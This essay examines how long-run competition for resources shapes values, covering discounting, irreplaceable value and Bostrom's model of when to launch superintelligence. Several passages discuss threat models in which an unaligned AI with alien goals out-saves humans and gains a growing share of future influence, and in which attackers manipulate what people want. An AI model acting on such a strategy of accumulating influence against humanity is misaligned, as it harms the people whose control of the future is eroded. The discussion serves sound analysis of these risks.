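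By the same formula, a population of programs that copied itself very quickly would discount the future steeply. A copy made today is worth more than one made tomorrow because it can make further copies in the meantime. The programs would therefore put everything into growth and nothing into early pleasures, unlike people who are impatient in the ordinary sense.

### Descendants who want descendants

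Even if patient owners come to control the future, they could want almost anything. Christiano expected selection to leave their goals open. Hanson makes a much narrower prediction in *On Evolved Values*, that our descendants will come to know explicitly that they value having more descendants.

Hanson reasons that humans have a jumble of habits and desires that led our ancestors to have descendants in the places where they lived. In new and varied surroundings, someone who simply wants more descendants can work out how to have them, while someone with the old jumble may get it wrong. He expects this to hold for both biological and artificial descendants, under any regime that leaves room for selection. If a world government decided who could reproduce, for example, selection would favour those best at influencing it.

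Hanson and Christiano agree that short-sighted people will lose influence, but disagree about whether a patient being is at a disadvantage if its final goal is something other than expansion. Christiano thinks that a good enough planner who wants happy lives will expand just as eagerly as one who wants expansion itself. He concedes that human organisations don't behave like this today, and that those that value growth for its own sake grow aggressively while others find it hard to pursue growth as a means without compromising their values. He hopes that better-designed organisations or machines could avoid this problem.

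The disagreement also depends on whether the contest ends. If selection never stops, there is never a safe time to start spending on happy lives, and Hanson looks right. The only escape he sees is a strong civilisation-wide government that halts evolution. He thinks this would work only until that civilisation met aliens, and would risk slow decay in the meantime, so he doesn't consider it worthwhile.

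Hanson's later post, *More On Evolved Values*, softens the prediction. He compares the conscious mind to a press secretary, whose job is to make the rest of the mind look good. Deep down, our descendants would still want long-run influence. But they would profess many different values, because people use what they hold sacred to show who their allies are, and different alliances need different signals. Their behaviour would have to match these professed values to some extent, since observers notice hypocrisy. They might therefore keep a forest standing for as long as protecting it was a useful way to show loyalty.

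### One per cent of the world, nine per cent of the savings

A difference in saving could shift influence much sooner than selection over many generations would, if AI systems with alien goals held even a small part of the world's wealth. Christiano (2019), in *The strategy-stealing assumption*, gives an example under "Other preferences", the last of his eleven ways the assumption could fail. An AI controls 1% of the world's resources and uses all of it to influence the future, while humans control 99% and use a tenth of their share, or 9.9% of the world's resources. The AI then has about 9.2% of the resources devoted to influencing the future, which Christiano rounds to 10%.

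He regards this as a one-time advantage. The humans start with 99 units of wealth against the AI's 1. If we count only the wealth that serves their long-term preferences, they in effect start with 9.9 units and can copy the AI's strategy from there. But this works only if they set those 9.9 units aside once and then leave them alone. Suppose instead that both sides earn 10% a year and the humans spend nine-tenths of their earnings every year. Their 99 units then grow at 1% a year while the AI's 1 unit grows at 10%, and the AI overtakes them after about 54 years.

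Christiano adds that the majority might take back this advantage, for instance by taxing savers. To return the AI to 1% of all savings in his example, the humans would have to take about 89% of what it had saved and save that money themselves. If they taxed all savings at the same rate and spent the money on present needs, the AI would still hold 9.2% of what was left.

Apart from differences in spending, Christiano mentions that people with scruples about how they acquire resources could fall behind rivals without any. He thinks strong scruples probably break the strategy-stealing assumption, unless the majority can agree to crush anyone unscrupulous. He isn't confident, but he doubts that such complications matter much overall, because he expects most short-term preferences to be compatible with gathering and defending resources.

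Wei Dai, commenting on Christiano's essay, found its treatment of long-term preferences "too glib". People might conclude on reflection that they should have given the long-term future much more weight. In that case, even a one-time advantage for the AI could lose humanity much of the future's potential value. Dai saw this as an example of a wider problem: an AI that respects its users' mistakes will do worse than one that pursues what they would want if they understood their own goals. Christiano replied that he also worries about people who don't understand or care about the long-term future, particularly that they might hand their resources to an unaligned AI because it seemed like a good idea at the time.

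How much the humans lose depends on how much the AI starts with. If it starts with 1% of the world's resources, its share of the savings rises by about eight percentage points, which is serious but leaves humans with most of the future. An AI that started with 10% would end up with 53%, and one that started with 20% would end up with 71%. Dai's objection is therefore much stronger if AI systems with alien goals already own a good deal of the world's resources.

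### A smaller share and the same forest

Dai's objection concerns people who would care more about the distant future if they thought harder. Other people might still care mostly about a grandmother or a forest, however hard they thought, and they may not lose much if their share of the world's resources shrinks.

Suppose an owner has 100 units of wealth, earns 10% a year, and pays 1 unit a year to protect a forest. She spends the other 9 units of income on her family and saves nothing. A rival also starts with 100 units but reinvests everything. After a century the rival has about 1.38 million units, and her share of their combined wealth has fallen from a half to less than one part in 13,000. But she has paid for every ranger the forest needed, so her goal of protecting it has been fully met. If she had sold the forest and copied her rival, she would have kept her half of the wealth but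 lost the forest she wanted it for.

The forest owner's value is *satiable*, meaning that a limited amount of resources satisfies it almost completely. She competes badly for share, but she needs only a little. The Eudaimonians' value is not satiable, because twice as many galaxies can hold twice as many happy lives. A smaller share reduces their fulfilment in direct proportion, but they can compete for share while giving up almost nothing.

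In *On Evolved Values*, Hanson acknowledges that people may be content to achieve their current values with their current resources, provided they accept that tendencies like theirs will become a declining fraction of future behaviour. Whether they can accept this depends on what they want. A nationalist who wants his country to be the most powerful in the world cannot, because his goal depends on his country's share of power. A woman who wants her forest to stand can accept the decline unless she also wants most people in the future to love forests as she does.

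A small share is safe only if it still covers what its owner wants to pay for. In Becker's model, the return on capital eventually falls to the discount rate of the most patient household. If the return fell from 10% to 0.5%, the forest owner's 100 units would earn only half a unit a year, and she would have to start selling capital to pay the rangers. She would need 200 units to pay them from income alone. The more patient her rivals are, the lower the final return is likely to be, and the more she needs to have saved before growth slows. While returns are high, she can build that reserve by saving some of the 9 units she spends on her family, without taking anything from the forest.

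Her property must also be secure, because a rival with nearly 14,000 times her wealth could probably take the forest by force despite her rangers.

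## What it is to value a particular thing rather than its kind

The woman who kept her forest could have sold it, copied her rival for a century and then planted a thousand forests. Keeping it was a serious mistake if any forest would have satisfied her, but not if she wanted that particular one. Philosophers disagree about what could justify wanting one thing and refusing an equally good substitute. Their answers differ on which things an owner must keep throughout a long race and which she could let go and bring back later.

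### A bias towards what already exists

G. A. Cohen, a political philosopher at Oxford, argued in his essay *Rescuing Conservatism* that we have reason to keep an existing valuable thing even when we could replace it with something somewhat better. If a painter finished a picture five minutes ago, there is already a reason not to scrape off the pigment and reuse it in a better picture. Other reasons can outweigh this one. A person may think a town was right to demolish an old building to make way for a magnificent new one, and still be distraught that the old one is gone.

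Cohen kept one eraser for his whole academic career. Matthes (2013), in *History, Value, and Irreplaceability*, quotes him as saying he would have hated to lose it even if he could have had another of the same off-round shape and dingy colour. The eraser had *personal value* for him, which depends on the owner's relation to the thing. *Particular value* doesn't depend on such a relation, so anyone, including a stranger, has some reason to spare a new painting simply because it is a valuable thing that exists. Cohen also thought we should accept some things as given rather than treat everything as ours to reshape.

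He admitted that his conservatism was "an expensive taste", since it means giving up improvements. Bader (2013), in a review of Cohen's *Finding Oneself in the Other*, expresses the price as a formula. If an existing thing has value x, and the bias in its favour is worth Δ(x), we should replace it with something of value y only if

y − x > Δ(x).

Suppose a town's library is worth 10 and the bias in favor of existing things adds 3. A new library worth 12 isn't enough of an improvement to justify replacing it, but one worth 14 is. If the town builds the one worth 12 anyway, that library gains a similar bias because it now exists, and the town should no longer replace it with the one worth 14. Yet the town would have done better to build the one worth 14 instead. Bader concludes from this and other puzzles that giving existing things extra value is a poor way to capture the thought that they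 matter in themselves. He finds it more promising to say that they have a status we should respect.

A bias of fixed size would also do little to protect the forest in a long competition. Cohen's bias might stop an owner from replacing the forest with a slightly better one, but compound growth offers much larger gains. In the earlier example, the forest tied up 10 units of wealth that would have grown to about 138,000 in a century. An owner who also valued happy lives would have to weigh the forest against all the happy lives that 138,000 units could make possible.

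### Respect, attachment and the good of the thing

Nebel (2022), in *Conservatisms about the Valuable*, separates three grounds for preserving a thing we could replace. He calls Cohen's view about particular value *existential conservatism*. On this view, if an existing thing is valuable apart from its usefulness, we have reason to preserve it, even when something equally good or better could replace it. Cohen based this on respect, because someone who happily swaps a fine statue for a slightly better one treats the first as a mere container for beauty.

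Nebel doubts that respect requires preservation. Suppose you pick up a $10 bill that a stranger dropped, and at that moment a $10 bill flies out of your pocket into the stranger's hands. Neither of you has anything to regret, because money is only a means to other things. Now suppose you own a dress that you value because it belonged to Princess Diana, and you lose it while acquiring another of her dresses, which you value in the same way and just as much. You don't value the first dress merely as a means, but Nebel thinks it isn't obvious that you have more to regret than you did with the money.

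He also thinks existential conservatism implies that we have reason to preserve too many things. We have no reason to preserve a sandcastle forever, even if we could. Someone enjoying a pleasant sensation also has no reason to hold on to it when a slightly better one is available.

Lost things are a further problem for existential conservatism. No known copy of the second book of Aristotle's *Poetics* survives. Suppose scholars found a fake written by the medieval philosopher Averroes, and could recover the real book only by destroying the fake. Nebel thinks they would have reason to do it. But existential conservatism gives them a reason to keep the fake and none to recover the original, because only the fake exists. By the same logic, the view would give an owner who had let her forest die no reason to bring it back.

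Nebel credits the second account, *attitudinal conservatism*, to the philosopher Samuel Scheffler. On this view, we have reason to preserve valuable things that we value, because being attached to something is part of valuing it. Scheffler thinks attachment requires acquaintance. Nobody is acquainted with a thing that doesn't exist yet, so we can't be attached to a future replacement as we are to the existing thing.

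On this account, we are attached to fewer things. We aren't attached to a passing sensation as we are to a friend, and someone may love a sandcastle partly because the tide will wash it away. The account can also support restoration. Aristotle's admirers might remain attached to his lost book, or to its memory, while not caring about the fake.

Nebel objects that attitudinal conservatism leaves out too much. He writes that he has some reason to preserve opera and your children, even though he doesn't value them. People would also have reason to save a distant wilderness that nobody had ever seen, even if destroying it made way for a more beautiful one. And if our thoughts of past things can give us reason to restore them, it is hard to see why our thoughts of future things shouldn't give us reason to create them.

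Nebel's own proposal, *object-affecting conservatism*, starts from the claim that value isn't like mass. If we replace one three-gram object with another, we still have three grams, but people aren't containers for a quantity of goodness that we can transfer from one to another. Some things have what Nebel calls status-value, which means they are worth caring about for their own sake. We have reason to want such things to fare well, and so we have reason to preserve them when, and because, preservation is good for them.

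Many philosophers hold that coming into existence can't be better for someone than never existing, because if they had never existed, there would have been nobody for whom that was worse. But a person who already exists can have a better life by living longer. So concern for what is good for people gives us a reason to keep existing people alive, but no reason to create others to replace them.

Nebel's test cases now have different answers. A pleasant sensation has no status-value, because we care about it for the sake of the person who feels it. It may be bad for a sandcastle if someone kicks it down early, but not good for it to stand forever. We may have reason to recover Aristotle's lost book if existing again would be good for it. The replacement may have a claim too, and then the right choice depends on how much each is worth caring about.

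How much an owner would have to do under this account depends on which things have status-value and can fare well or badly. If only sentient beings qualify, she is required to keep her grandmother alive but has no reason to preserve the forest for its own sake. Nebel leans towards a broader view that includes ecosystems, sculptures and friendships, though he doesn't insist on it, or even on the truth of object-affecting conservatism. On the broader view, an owner has some reason to pay for the upkeep of a vast number of things, including many that nobody loves.

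### Attachments that fade

Quigley (2024), in *Conservatism and Justified Attachment*, argues that Nebel hasn't explained restoration. In Nebel's examples, anyone would prefer the original because it is better than its replacement. If the two were equally good, the replacement would also have status-value, and it would have the advantage of existing.

Quigley thinks attachment explains the cases better. People become familiar with a house or a car by living with it, and losing it hurts. They want it back at first, then gradually get used to something else. Attachment also explains the case of Cohen's eraser, which had no special merit apart from its owner's fondness for it. It even applies to some things that have never existed. Someone who has spent years designing a dream home has reason to want that home rather than a very different one that is slightly better by some objective standard.

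Quigley argues that people who are always ready to swap what they have for something better are unlikely to be content. This is his reply to the suggestion that we should train ourselves out of such attachments because they make us turn down improvements. He isn't troubled by Nebel's example of an unseen wilderness, because he is trying to explain an everyday disposition, and few people have everyday feelings about places nobody has seen.

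If Quigley is right, the reason to restore a forest weakens as people forget it. That is a serious problem for a plan to give up a forest now and restore it after a thousand years, because everybody who knew it will be dead by then. An AI with fixed goals might still carry out the plan, but perhaps for people who no longer wanted the forest.

Quigley discusses a thought experiment by the philosopher O'Brien that bears more directly on deferral. In one history, a valuable thing has always existed and then ceases to exist at a certain moment. In the other, the same thing begins to exist at that moment and lasts forever. Existential conservatives should prefer the second history, because it contains no destruction. Quigley isn't sure that someone indifferent between the two would be mistaken. For such a person, having the thing later is as good as having it now, provided it is the same thing.

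### Loving a person and loving her qualities

Grau's *Irreplaceability and Unique Value* begins with a dog called Missy, whose wealthy owners paid for a $2.3 million project to clone her. They accepted that the clone would not be Missy, but hoped to go on loving in the new dog what they had loved in her. Some critics called the owners too sentimental, but Grau thinks they weren't sentimental enough. If their love could move so easily to another dog with the same coat and temperament, perhaps they had loved only those traits and not Missy herself.

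The seventeenth-century philosopher Blaise Pascal concluded that we never love a person, only their qualities. A man who loves a woman for her beauty will stop loving her if smallpox destroys it, and someone loved for their judgement or memory can lose those too.

Grau imagines that a close friend of yours moves to a distant planet exactly like Earth, where she will pursue the same plans with the same success, and that you will never have contact with her again. An exact physical and psychological duplicate, created just before she leaves, takes over her life here. The duplicate has all your friend's qualities, and your friend is doing well, but most people would still feel that they had lost something. If you were the one leaving and your friend didn't mind having your duplicate instead, you might wonder whether she had ever really loved you.

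Grau explains this by the history that friends and lovers share. The duplicate may seem to remember a holiday you took together, but she wasn't there. This kind of value therefore can't be intrinsic in the sense used by the philosopher G. E. Moore, who held that a thing's intrinsic value depends only on its own nature, so an exact copy must have just as much. A child's crude drawing may have almost no intrinsic value and still be irreplaceable to a parent.

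Reasons for loving someone normally apply to anybody with the same qualities, so they can't fully explain why we love that person in particular. Grau accepts this and thinks love is partly unreasoned, without being irrational. People can also love again after a loss. Matthes cites Dan Moller, who reports that people are surprisingly resilient when a life partner dies and tend to remarry quickly. Matthes notes that remarrying need not mean the dead partner was easy to replace. Still, if survivors can be happy again, the loss may do them less lasting damage than they expected, though the death is just as bad for the person who died.

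### A history that several things share

Matthes calls a thing irreplaceable only if no plausible substitute would be valuable in the same way. He argues that being valued for its history doesn't by itself make a thing irreplaceable. Every umbrella has a unique history, but most people will happily accept a new one.

Several things may share the history that matters to someone. If you want something that belonged to your great-grandmother, you might be as happy with one of her heirlooms as with another. Grau gives the example of Jimi Hendrix's guitars. A fan who wants a guitar that Hendrix played will swap one for another but refuse a perfect copy, while a fan who wants the one he played at Woodstock will refuse a copy and any other guitar he played.

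Matthes also imagines your grandfather's ring splitting into two rings with the same past. You would have no reason to prefer either, and you would still value both for their history. He thinks historical objects matter because they connect us with a past we can't visit, and several objects can provide the same connection.

Bradford (2024), in *Irreplaceable Value*, points out that no new object can acquire the property of having been painted by Michelangelo. On her account, a thing's value is irreplaceable when properties of this sort are central to what makes it valuable. She requires them to be central because almost everything has some property that can't occur again. The specks of dirt in a sunset cloud have their own histories, for example, but different specks would have made the sunset just as beautiful. History does matter to the value of an old chair's worn surface, because recent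 dirt would make it a fake.

Irreplaceable things can still be worth giving up. Bradford doesn't think anybody should live on thin gruel to save a mediocre painting. But she holds that our reasons to protect an irreplaceable thing grow stronger as fewer of its kind remain. About 650 Stradivarius violins exist, and she would go much further to protect the last one than any one of the 650. She draws this relationship as a curve resembling y = 1/x. If it followed that curve exactly, losing all but 65 of the violins would make each survivor ten times as irreplaceable.

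An owner who loves Stradivarius violins in general can keep a few in separate vaults, so that if one is lost she still has others. That makes her much safer than the owner of a single forest. But she has to keep some of the violins throughout the race, because however wealthy she is at the end, she can't have another one made.

### Equal weight without interchangeability

A utilitarian who wants as much happiness as possible seems to treat people as interchangeable, since the total stays the same if one person dies and an equally happy person takes his place. Richard Chappell, who defends utilitarianism, thinks critics who make this objection confuse equal value with interchangeability. In his blog post *Equal vs Identical Value* (2009), a builder who loses a hammer and immediately gets another that works as well has lost nothing that matters. But if Bob dies and an equally happy Sally comes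 to exist, something of value has been lost, even though the outcome may be as good as before.

Chappell, in *Value Receptacles*, imagines two poison victims and a utilitarian, Connie, who has enough antidote for one of them. If Connie feels as indifferent about whom to save as she would about choosing between a $20 bill and two tens, Chappell thinks she is making a deep moral mistake. She should feel torn, because each victim's welfare is a separate thing worth wanting, even though the two weigh the same. Similarly, someone who invests $5 to earn $10 has nothing to regret, but someone who harms one person to help another much more should regret the harm for the first person's sake, even if the choice was right.

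Chappell originally treated chickens as interchangeable, assuming that only their total welfare mattered. When a reader of the blog post asked about cats and dogs, he replied that anyone who thinks we should care about individual animals should probably extend his account to them.

This is a good answer to the charge that maximisers can't value individuals, but it wouldn't protect an individual from a maximiser in a long contest. Connie might grieve for every grandmother and forest she gave up, and still give them all up if she gained enough happy lives in return. She would then expand exactly as fast as a maximiser who felt nothing, because an owner's expansion tax depends on what she refuses to trade, and regret alone doesn't add to it.

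### Would an exact copy do?

Suppose a machine could copy any object atom for atom, but destroyed the original in the process. Someone who values a painting only for its appearance should be happy to use it. Anyone who values only the qualities that Moore called intrinsic should be happy to use it too, since the copy has all of them.

Cohen, Scheffler and Nebel would each have a reason to hesitate before letting the machine destroy an object and replace it with a perfect copy. Cohen wanted to respect the existing object, and the copy is a different one. The owner Scheffler describes is attached to the original, although she might become attached to the copy in time, especially if nobody told her about the switch. On Nebel's account, making a copy does nothing for the object that was destroyed. For Matthes and Bradford, the answer depends on whether the object's history is part of what makes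 it valuable. A perfect copy of the Sistine Chapel ceiling would be as beautiful as the original, but it would lack the history of having been painted by Michelangelo.

Psychologists have tried a version of this test on children. Bruce Hood and Paul Bloom's *Children prefer certain individuals over perfect duplicates* (2008) reports that young children were less willing to accept an identical replacement for an attachment object, such as a toy they slept with, than for another favourite toy. According to the University of Bristol's *Why children love their security blankets*, the researchers showed children aged three to six a machine that seemed to copy objects but was really a conjurer's cabinet, into which a hidden assistant slipped replicas. A quarter of the children refused to have their attachment object copied. Most of those who agreed wanted the original back.

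A child who won't put a toy into a strange machine may simply be afraid of losing it, or may doubt that the copy will be perfect. A second study helps to rule out these explanations. Six-year-olds saw the machine copy a metal goblet. Those who were told that the goblet was special because it was made of precious metal thought the copy was worth as much as the original. Those who were told that it had once belonged to the Queen thought the original was worth more. Both groups saw the same machine, so doubts about its accuracy can't easily explain the difference.

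The University of Bristol also reports Hood's view that we would prefer an original even to a copy that matched it atom for atom, because we think of the original as having an essence. His experiments make that plausible, though the children saw only objects that looked the same. The experiments don't show whether the preference is justified. It might rest on a false belief, such as that some invisible substance rubs off on the Queen's goblet, or on one that could be true, such as that she once owned it.

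Someone may also refuse a copy of an animal because she thinks it is incomplete. In *Do children think that duplicating the body also duplicates the mind?*, Hood, Gjersoe and Bloom showed five- and six-year-olds a live hamster that a machine had apparently duplicated. The children thought the duplicate had more of the original's physical properties than of its memories. A better machine might change the mind of someone who refuses a copy for this reason, but no improvement to the machine would satisfy someone who cares about the original's history.

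### What an owner has to keep

An owner who will accept a copy of a thing can defer almost everything, because she needs to keep only a description of it and enough resources to rebuild it later. Someone who values that particular thing has to preserve the original.

| What the owner wants | Would an exact copy do? | What she must keep during the race |
|---|---|---|
| A painting that looks like this one | Yes | A good enough description |
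| Any guitar that Hendrix played | No, but another of his guitars would | At least one of them |
| The guitar he played at Woodstock | No | That guitar |
| A particular living friend | No | The friend, alive |

The description can be small if it only has to capture what the owner cares about. An image detailed enough to reproduce a painting's appearance might take a few gigabytes, not much more than the instruction about happy lives in Shulman's probes. A complete record of every atom would be another matter. A human body contains roughly 7 × 10^27 atoms. At only ten bits for each atom, and with a memory that stored one bit per atom, the record would need ten times as many atoms as the body. It would be simpler to keep the original. Anyone hoping to store a forest or a person as a description would therefore need a much coarser one, and would have to decide which details could be left out.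 (Whether a running scan of somebody's brain would be that person is a separate dispute.)

An owner who would accept only the original can still wait with little loss if it survives storage, as the sealed archive and the Woodstock guitar do. Someone who values a particular friend can't wait in the same way, because a friend can't be put in storage.

An owner who isn't sure whether a copy would satisfy her has a reason to keep the original for now. She can describe it later if she decides a copy is enough. If she destroys it and then finds she cared about its history, she can't get it back, however much wealth she has gained.

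## People now alive

For most people, the obvious tied value is that particular people stay alive. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), the philosopher Nick Bostrom estimates that 170,000 people die each day, or about 62 million a year. The forest owner could avoid most of her tax by letting her money grow for 23 years before hiring any rangers, if she was willing to risk the forest. At today's rate, about 1.4 billion people would die in those 23 years, and no amount of money could bring them back.

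A cure for ageing would delay this deadline but not remove it. Bostrom supposes that medicine might keep everyone's risk of death at the level of a healthy 20-year-old, about 0.07% a year, which gives a life expectancy of 1,400 years. Accidents and violence would still kill half of today's people within 970 years. After about 32,000 years, the expected number of survivors out of 8 billion would fall below one. Shulman's race lasts for billions of years, so people who hoped to see the end of it would need far better protection than a 20-year-old has today, or some way to pause their lives.

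### What a year's delay loses

Delay also loses something if it doesn't matter who in particular is alive. Bostrom (2003) estimated the loss in *Astronomical Waste*. The Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes ours, has about 10^13 stars. He assumed that each star could power 10^42 computer operations a second and that simulating a human mind takes about 10^17. Each star could then support 10^25 simulated people. Delaying settlement of the supercluster by a century would lose about 10^38 lives, or 10^29 every second. Even if only biological people count and each star supports 10 billion of them, every second of delay would lose more than ten trillion lives.

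Bostrom nevertheless concluded that a utilitarian should put safety before speed. Galaxies last for billions of years, so if the resources are usable for a billion years, a delay of 10 million years wastes only 1% of them. He therefore judged that reducing the risk of extinction by one percentage point was worth a delay of over 10 million years. The loss per second is enormous in absolute terms but tiny as a share of the total, so happy lives can be postponed, and no particular person is waiting for them.

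On a person-affecting view, our obligations are mainly to people who exist or will exist anyway, and lives that never begin are not losses. Extinction in 2003 would have taken perhaps 40 years of life, on average, from each of six billion people. Bostrom thought that, on this view, preventing extinction would be very important but not more important than everything else, because poverty, hunger and disease do harm on a comparable scale.

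Some people now alive might survive long enough to share in the wealth of a settled galaxy, and Bostrom thought it would be overconfident to put the chance below 1%. That possibility makes extinction a far greater loss for them, as it does dying of old age shortly before a cure for aging. A total utilitarian should always choose safety over speed when the two conflict, but someone with a person-affecting view has to weigh the risk of a catastrophe against the certainty that people will die during the delay.

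### Surgery for a fatal condition

Bostrom's 2026 paper works out that trade-off for superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. Some critics compare building it to playing Russian roulette. Bostrom prefers to compare it to operating on a heart patient who may die in surgery but will certainly die without it.

In his simplest model, people have 40 years left on average without superintelligence and 1,400 with it, unless launching it kills everyone. If x is the probability that it does, launching raises life expectancy when

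(1 − x) · 1,400 > 40,

that is, when x is below about 97%. The figure depends heavily on a cure for ageing. If superintelligence gave people only 20 extra years, the limit would be 33%.

Bostrom then lets people wait while safety research reduces the danger. Suppose people die at a rate m0 before the launch and m1 after a successful one, and the risk of catastrophe starts at p0 and falls at a rate r. The launch date that maximises expected years of life is

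t* = (1/r) · ln[ p0(m0 + r) / (m0 − m1) ],

or immediately if this is negative. It follows that people should launch once the risk has fallen to (m0 − m1)/(m0 + r), however high it was at the start. The table gives that level, worked out from the formula, beside waiting times from the online version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*.

| Yearly cut in risk | Launch once risk is down to | Wait if risk starts at 20% | Wait if it starts at 50% | Wait if it starts at 80% |
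|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 69% | None | None | 14.3 years |
| 10% | 19% | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50% | 3% | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 1% | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

(The formula reproduces these entries, but not one for a starting risk of 95% and a yearly cut of 1%. The paper has 14.3 years, where the formula gives 31.4.)

In the first row, the starting risk is 50% and falls by 1% a year. Someone who counts only the years lived by people now alive would launch at once. A total utilitarian who expects a billion years of resources would wait about 1,500 years, assuming that safety work continued at the same pace and nothing else threatened extinction.

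One simplification makes the waits in the table too short. Bostrom turns 40 remaining years into a constant death rate of 1 in 40, or 2.5% a year. The actual rate is under 0.8% (62 million deaths among 8 billion people), because most people die late in life. When deciding whether to wait another year, the relevant deaths are those that would happen in that year. At today's rate, and with risk falling 10% a year, the condition for launching isn't met until the risk is about 6%. The table gives a wait of eight months for a starting risk of 20%, but the risk would take about eleven years to fall to 6%, or somewhat less once we allow for today's population growing older.

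Impatience also lowers the risk that people should accept. If they discount future years of life at 3% a year, the limit in the simplest model falls from 97% to about 44%. Bostrom tries several such changes, including making life after the launch better and giving extra years less value in an already long life. Long waits remain unusual, because in most cases either the danger falls quickly or waiting achieves too little. Another model assumes that safety work speeds up once researchers can study the finished system. In that model, the best choice is often to reach that point quickly and then pause for some months or a few years before full use.

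A value that centres on living people gradually becomes deferrable as their mortality falls. Bostrom reckons that if ageing slowed by 90% in five years' time, a 50-year delay would carry about the same risk of death as a delay of less than ten years today. In one of his scenarios with a starting risk of 50%, the best pause after the system is ready lasts 1.3 years. It rises to 6.3 years if mortality has already fallen to 1 in 1,400, and to 14.9 years if people also discount the future at only 1.5%.

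People also disagree about when to launch because some have less time left to live than others. The old and the sick gain from an early launch, while the young have time to wait for a safer one. Concern for family can reverse these preferences, so a grandfather may favor delay for his grandchildren's sake while they favor an early launch for his. Bostrom doesn't claim to have settled the policy question. He leaves out the interests of possible future generations and lists many ways a pause could go wrong.

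In *full speed ahead*, the mathematician Olle Häggström reads Bostrom's paper as mostly in favour of rushing, a position he finds abhorrent in present circumstances. He is 58 and fears that AI may kill him before he reaches 65. Someone who shares Bostrom's concern for existing people can still reject the haste if they think the risk is high and that more time would reduce it substantially.

Haste also hurts an owner in the competition for resources. Launching at a 19% risk of catastrophe reduces her expected share of the future by 19%, and if her values can wait, she could avoid most of that loss by delaying. But if a rival is going to launch anyway, her delay may not save anyone.

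### Where an AI finds out what people want

The reasons given so far for keeping people alive depend on somebody wanting them to live. An AI may also need people alive to know what it should do. Christiano points out that "do what this human wants" is a simple description of human values only for someone who has access to the human. If she dies before working out what she wants, the AI can't ask her. A paperclip maximiser would still know what to make if every human died, because its whole goal fits in its memory.

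Christiano describes humans as both an "object of preferences" and a "repository of values", and he thinks the difficulty of separating these roles may make people harder to defend. A rival that neither cares about humans nor relies on them to hold its values can threaten them with a plague. He says machines could instead be more vulnerable, since they depend on complicated infrastructure that might turn out more fragile than the ecosystems people rely on.

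If an AI does whatever Paul wants, an attacker can succeed by changing what Paul wants, without killing him. Paul can protect himself by talking to others only under very controlled conditions, but Christiano suspects that many people would find this harder to bear than physical isolation. These restrictions could also defeat the purpose of protecting Paul if he needs other people's arguments to work out what he values.

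People may be easier to persuade of some ideas than of others. Christiano imagines a world where it is easier to win people over to maximising the complexity of the universe than to subtler aims. Believers in complexity could then gain influence by persuasion, and their opponents couldn't copy the method. He considers this more important than the frailty of human bodies, because it could happen before anyone builds a powerful AI.

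Christiano wants AI to serve the preferences people would have on reflection. In a comment on his essay, riceissa asked whether the human would do the reflecting or the AI would predict the result. The answer affects how long the AI needs the person. If it could predict the result accurately, it would need her only until it had learned how she thinks. If she has to do the reflecting herself, the AI may have to keep her alive, sane and free from manipulation for decades. She may insist on that protection even if the AI can predict the result, because nobody can check the prediction once she is gone.

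Lukas Finnveden, also commenting on Christiano's essay, sorted nine of its eleven possible failures into three groups:

- Some goals make it easier to gather flexible influence. People can more easily build AI systems and institutions that pursue goals whose achievement is easy to check, and allies can coordinate more easily around simple goals.
- The symmetry argument assumes that one side's gain is the other's loss. In reality a group can threaten to destroy things, or leave larger groups to pay for preventing extinction.
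- People want more than flexible influence. They want to stay alive, for example, and to stay in touch with the world without going insane.

Frailty and persuasion belong to both the first group and the third, because people hold values and are also what many values are about. These two roles create problems that need different remedies. A perfect record of what a woman wants would let her AI keep acting on her wishes after her death, but it wouldn't help a grandson who wanted her to live.

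### Cold storage

Christiano thinks people could, as an extreme measure, go into cold storage and have their AI revive them later. If this worked, it would preserve a person for later, as freezing preserves an embryo. Christiano expects that most people would be very unhappy with a world where cold storage became necessary, but he thinks it almost certainly won't be.

Cryonics organisations already store the dead in the hope of reviving them. Asterisk's *Brain Freeze* describes a procedure that has changed little since the early 1970s. After death, helpers cool the body, inject a blood thinner and keep the blood moving with chest compressions. A team from Alcor, one of these organisations, then connects a heart bypass machine, washes out the blood and slowly replaces it with a mixture containing antifreeze.

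Storage afterwards takes very little upkeep. Walsroder Zeitung's *Ewiges Leben zum Preis eines Hauses* ("Eternal life for the price of a house", 2026) describes a building in Arizona with dozens of steel cylinders nearly three metres high. The cylinders have no power supply, and someone tops up the liquid nitrogen once a week.

Nobody has revived a stored person. The best recent evidence, from a 2026 experiment on pigs, concerns the brain's structure. Future Timeline (2026) reports that brains preserved quickly enough kept their cell membranes and synapses, the junctions between neurons, well enough for researchers to trace connections in three dimensions. The researchers didn't recover any brain activity, consciousness or memory. Their results suggest that the wiring can survive preservation, but don't show whether it holds everything that makes up a mind, or whether anyone could ever restart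 it.

Doctors are divided over preserving dying patients for future revival. *Physician estimates of the feasibility of preserving the dying for future revival* (2026) surveyed 334 American physicians. Their median estimate was a 25.5% chance that preservation in ideal conditions keeps enough information for revival, though 47% found revival somewhat or very implausible. About half were comfortable with patients choosing preservation, and 30% were uncomfortable. The probability estimates are guesses, since no doctor has seen a revival, and they concern only whether the information survives. Physicians who knew more about preservation gave higher estimates, perhaps because they understood it better or because enthusiasts read more about it.

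By Bostrom's arithmetic, even a small chance of revival would be worth taking. If revival always worked when the information survived, and gave people 1,400 more years, a 25.5% chance that the information survives would be worth about 357 expected years, far more than the 40 an average person has left. But they could live out those 40 years before going into storage, so expected lifespan gives them no reason to do so earlier.

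As with the forest, an owner in a race would save most by avoiding upkeep in the early years. But healthy people have the most to lose from entering storage then, and many would refuse. Someone who wants his grandmother's company would also refuse to store her, because he couldn't talk to her while she was in storage. He also couldn't keep a copy of her elsewhere, so one missed nitrogen delivery could mean losing her permanently.

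Storage at least protects a person from persuasion, though it also prevents her from reflecting. Her AI could gather flexible influence in the meantime and ask her what to do with it when she wakes.

### Uploading

To upload someone, engineers would have to scan her brain in enough detail to run a working model of it on a computer, which nobody has done. *Six wild ideas for perpetuating your mind* (2026) lists uploading alongside freezing brains and augmenting living ones, but notes that it is still hard to say where in the brain a particular memory is stored. According to Future Timeline, the researchers behind the pig experiment think their kind of preservation might support whole-brain models in the distant future.

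If uploading worked, it would save far more resources than cold storage would. Bostrom's 2003 figures allow 10^25 simulated people per star, so everyone now alive would need less than a quadrillionth of one star's capacity. If they stayed biological, they would need four-fifths of it, on his deliberately cautious figure of 10 billion people per star. The uploads' owner could also pause them for a million years, keep copies in ten thousand places and send them out with her probes. Caring for living people could then be postponed almost as easily as carrying out the Eudaimonians' instruction about happy lives.

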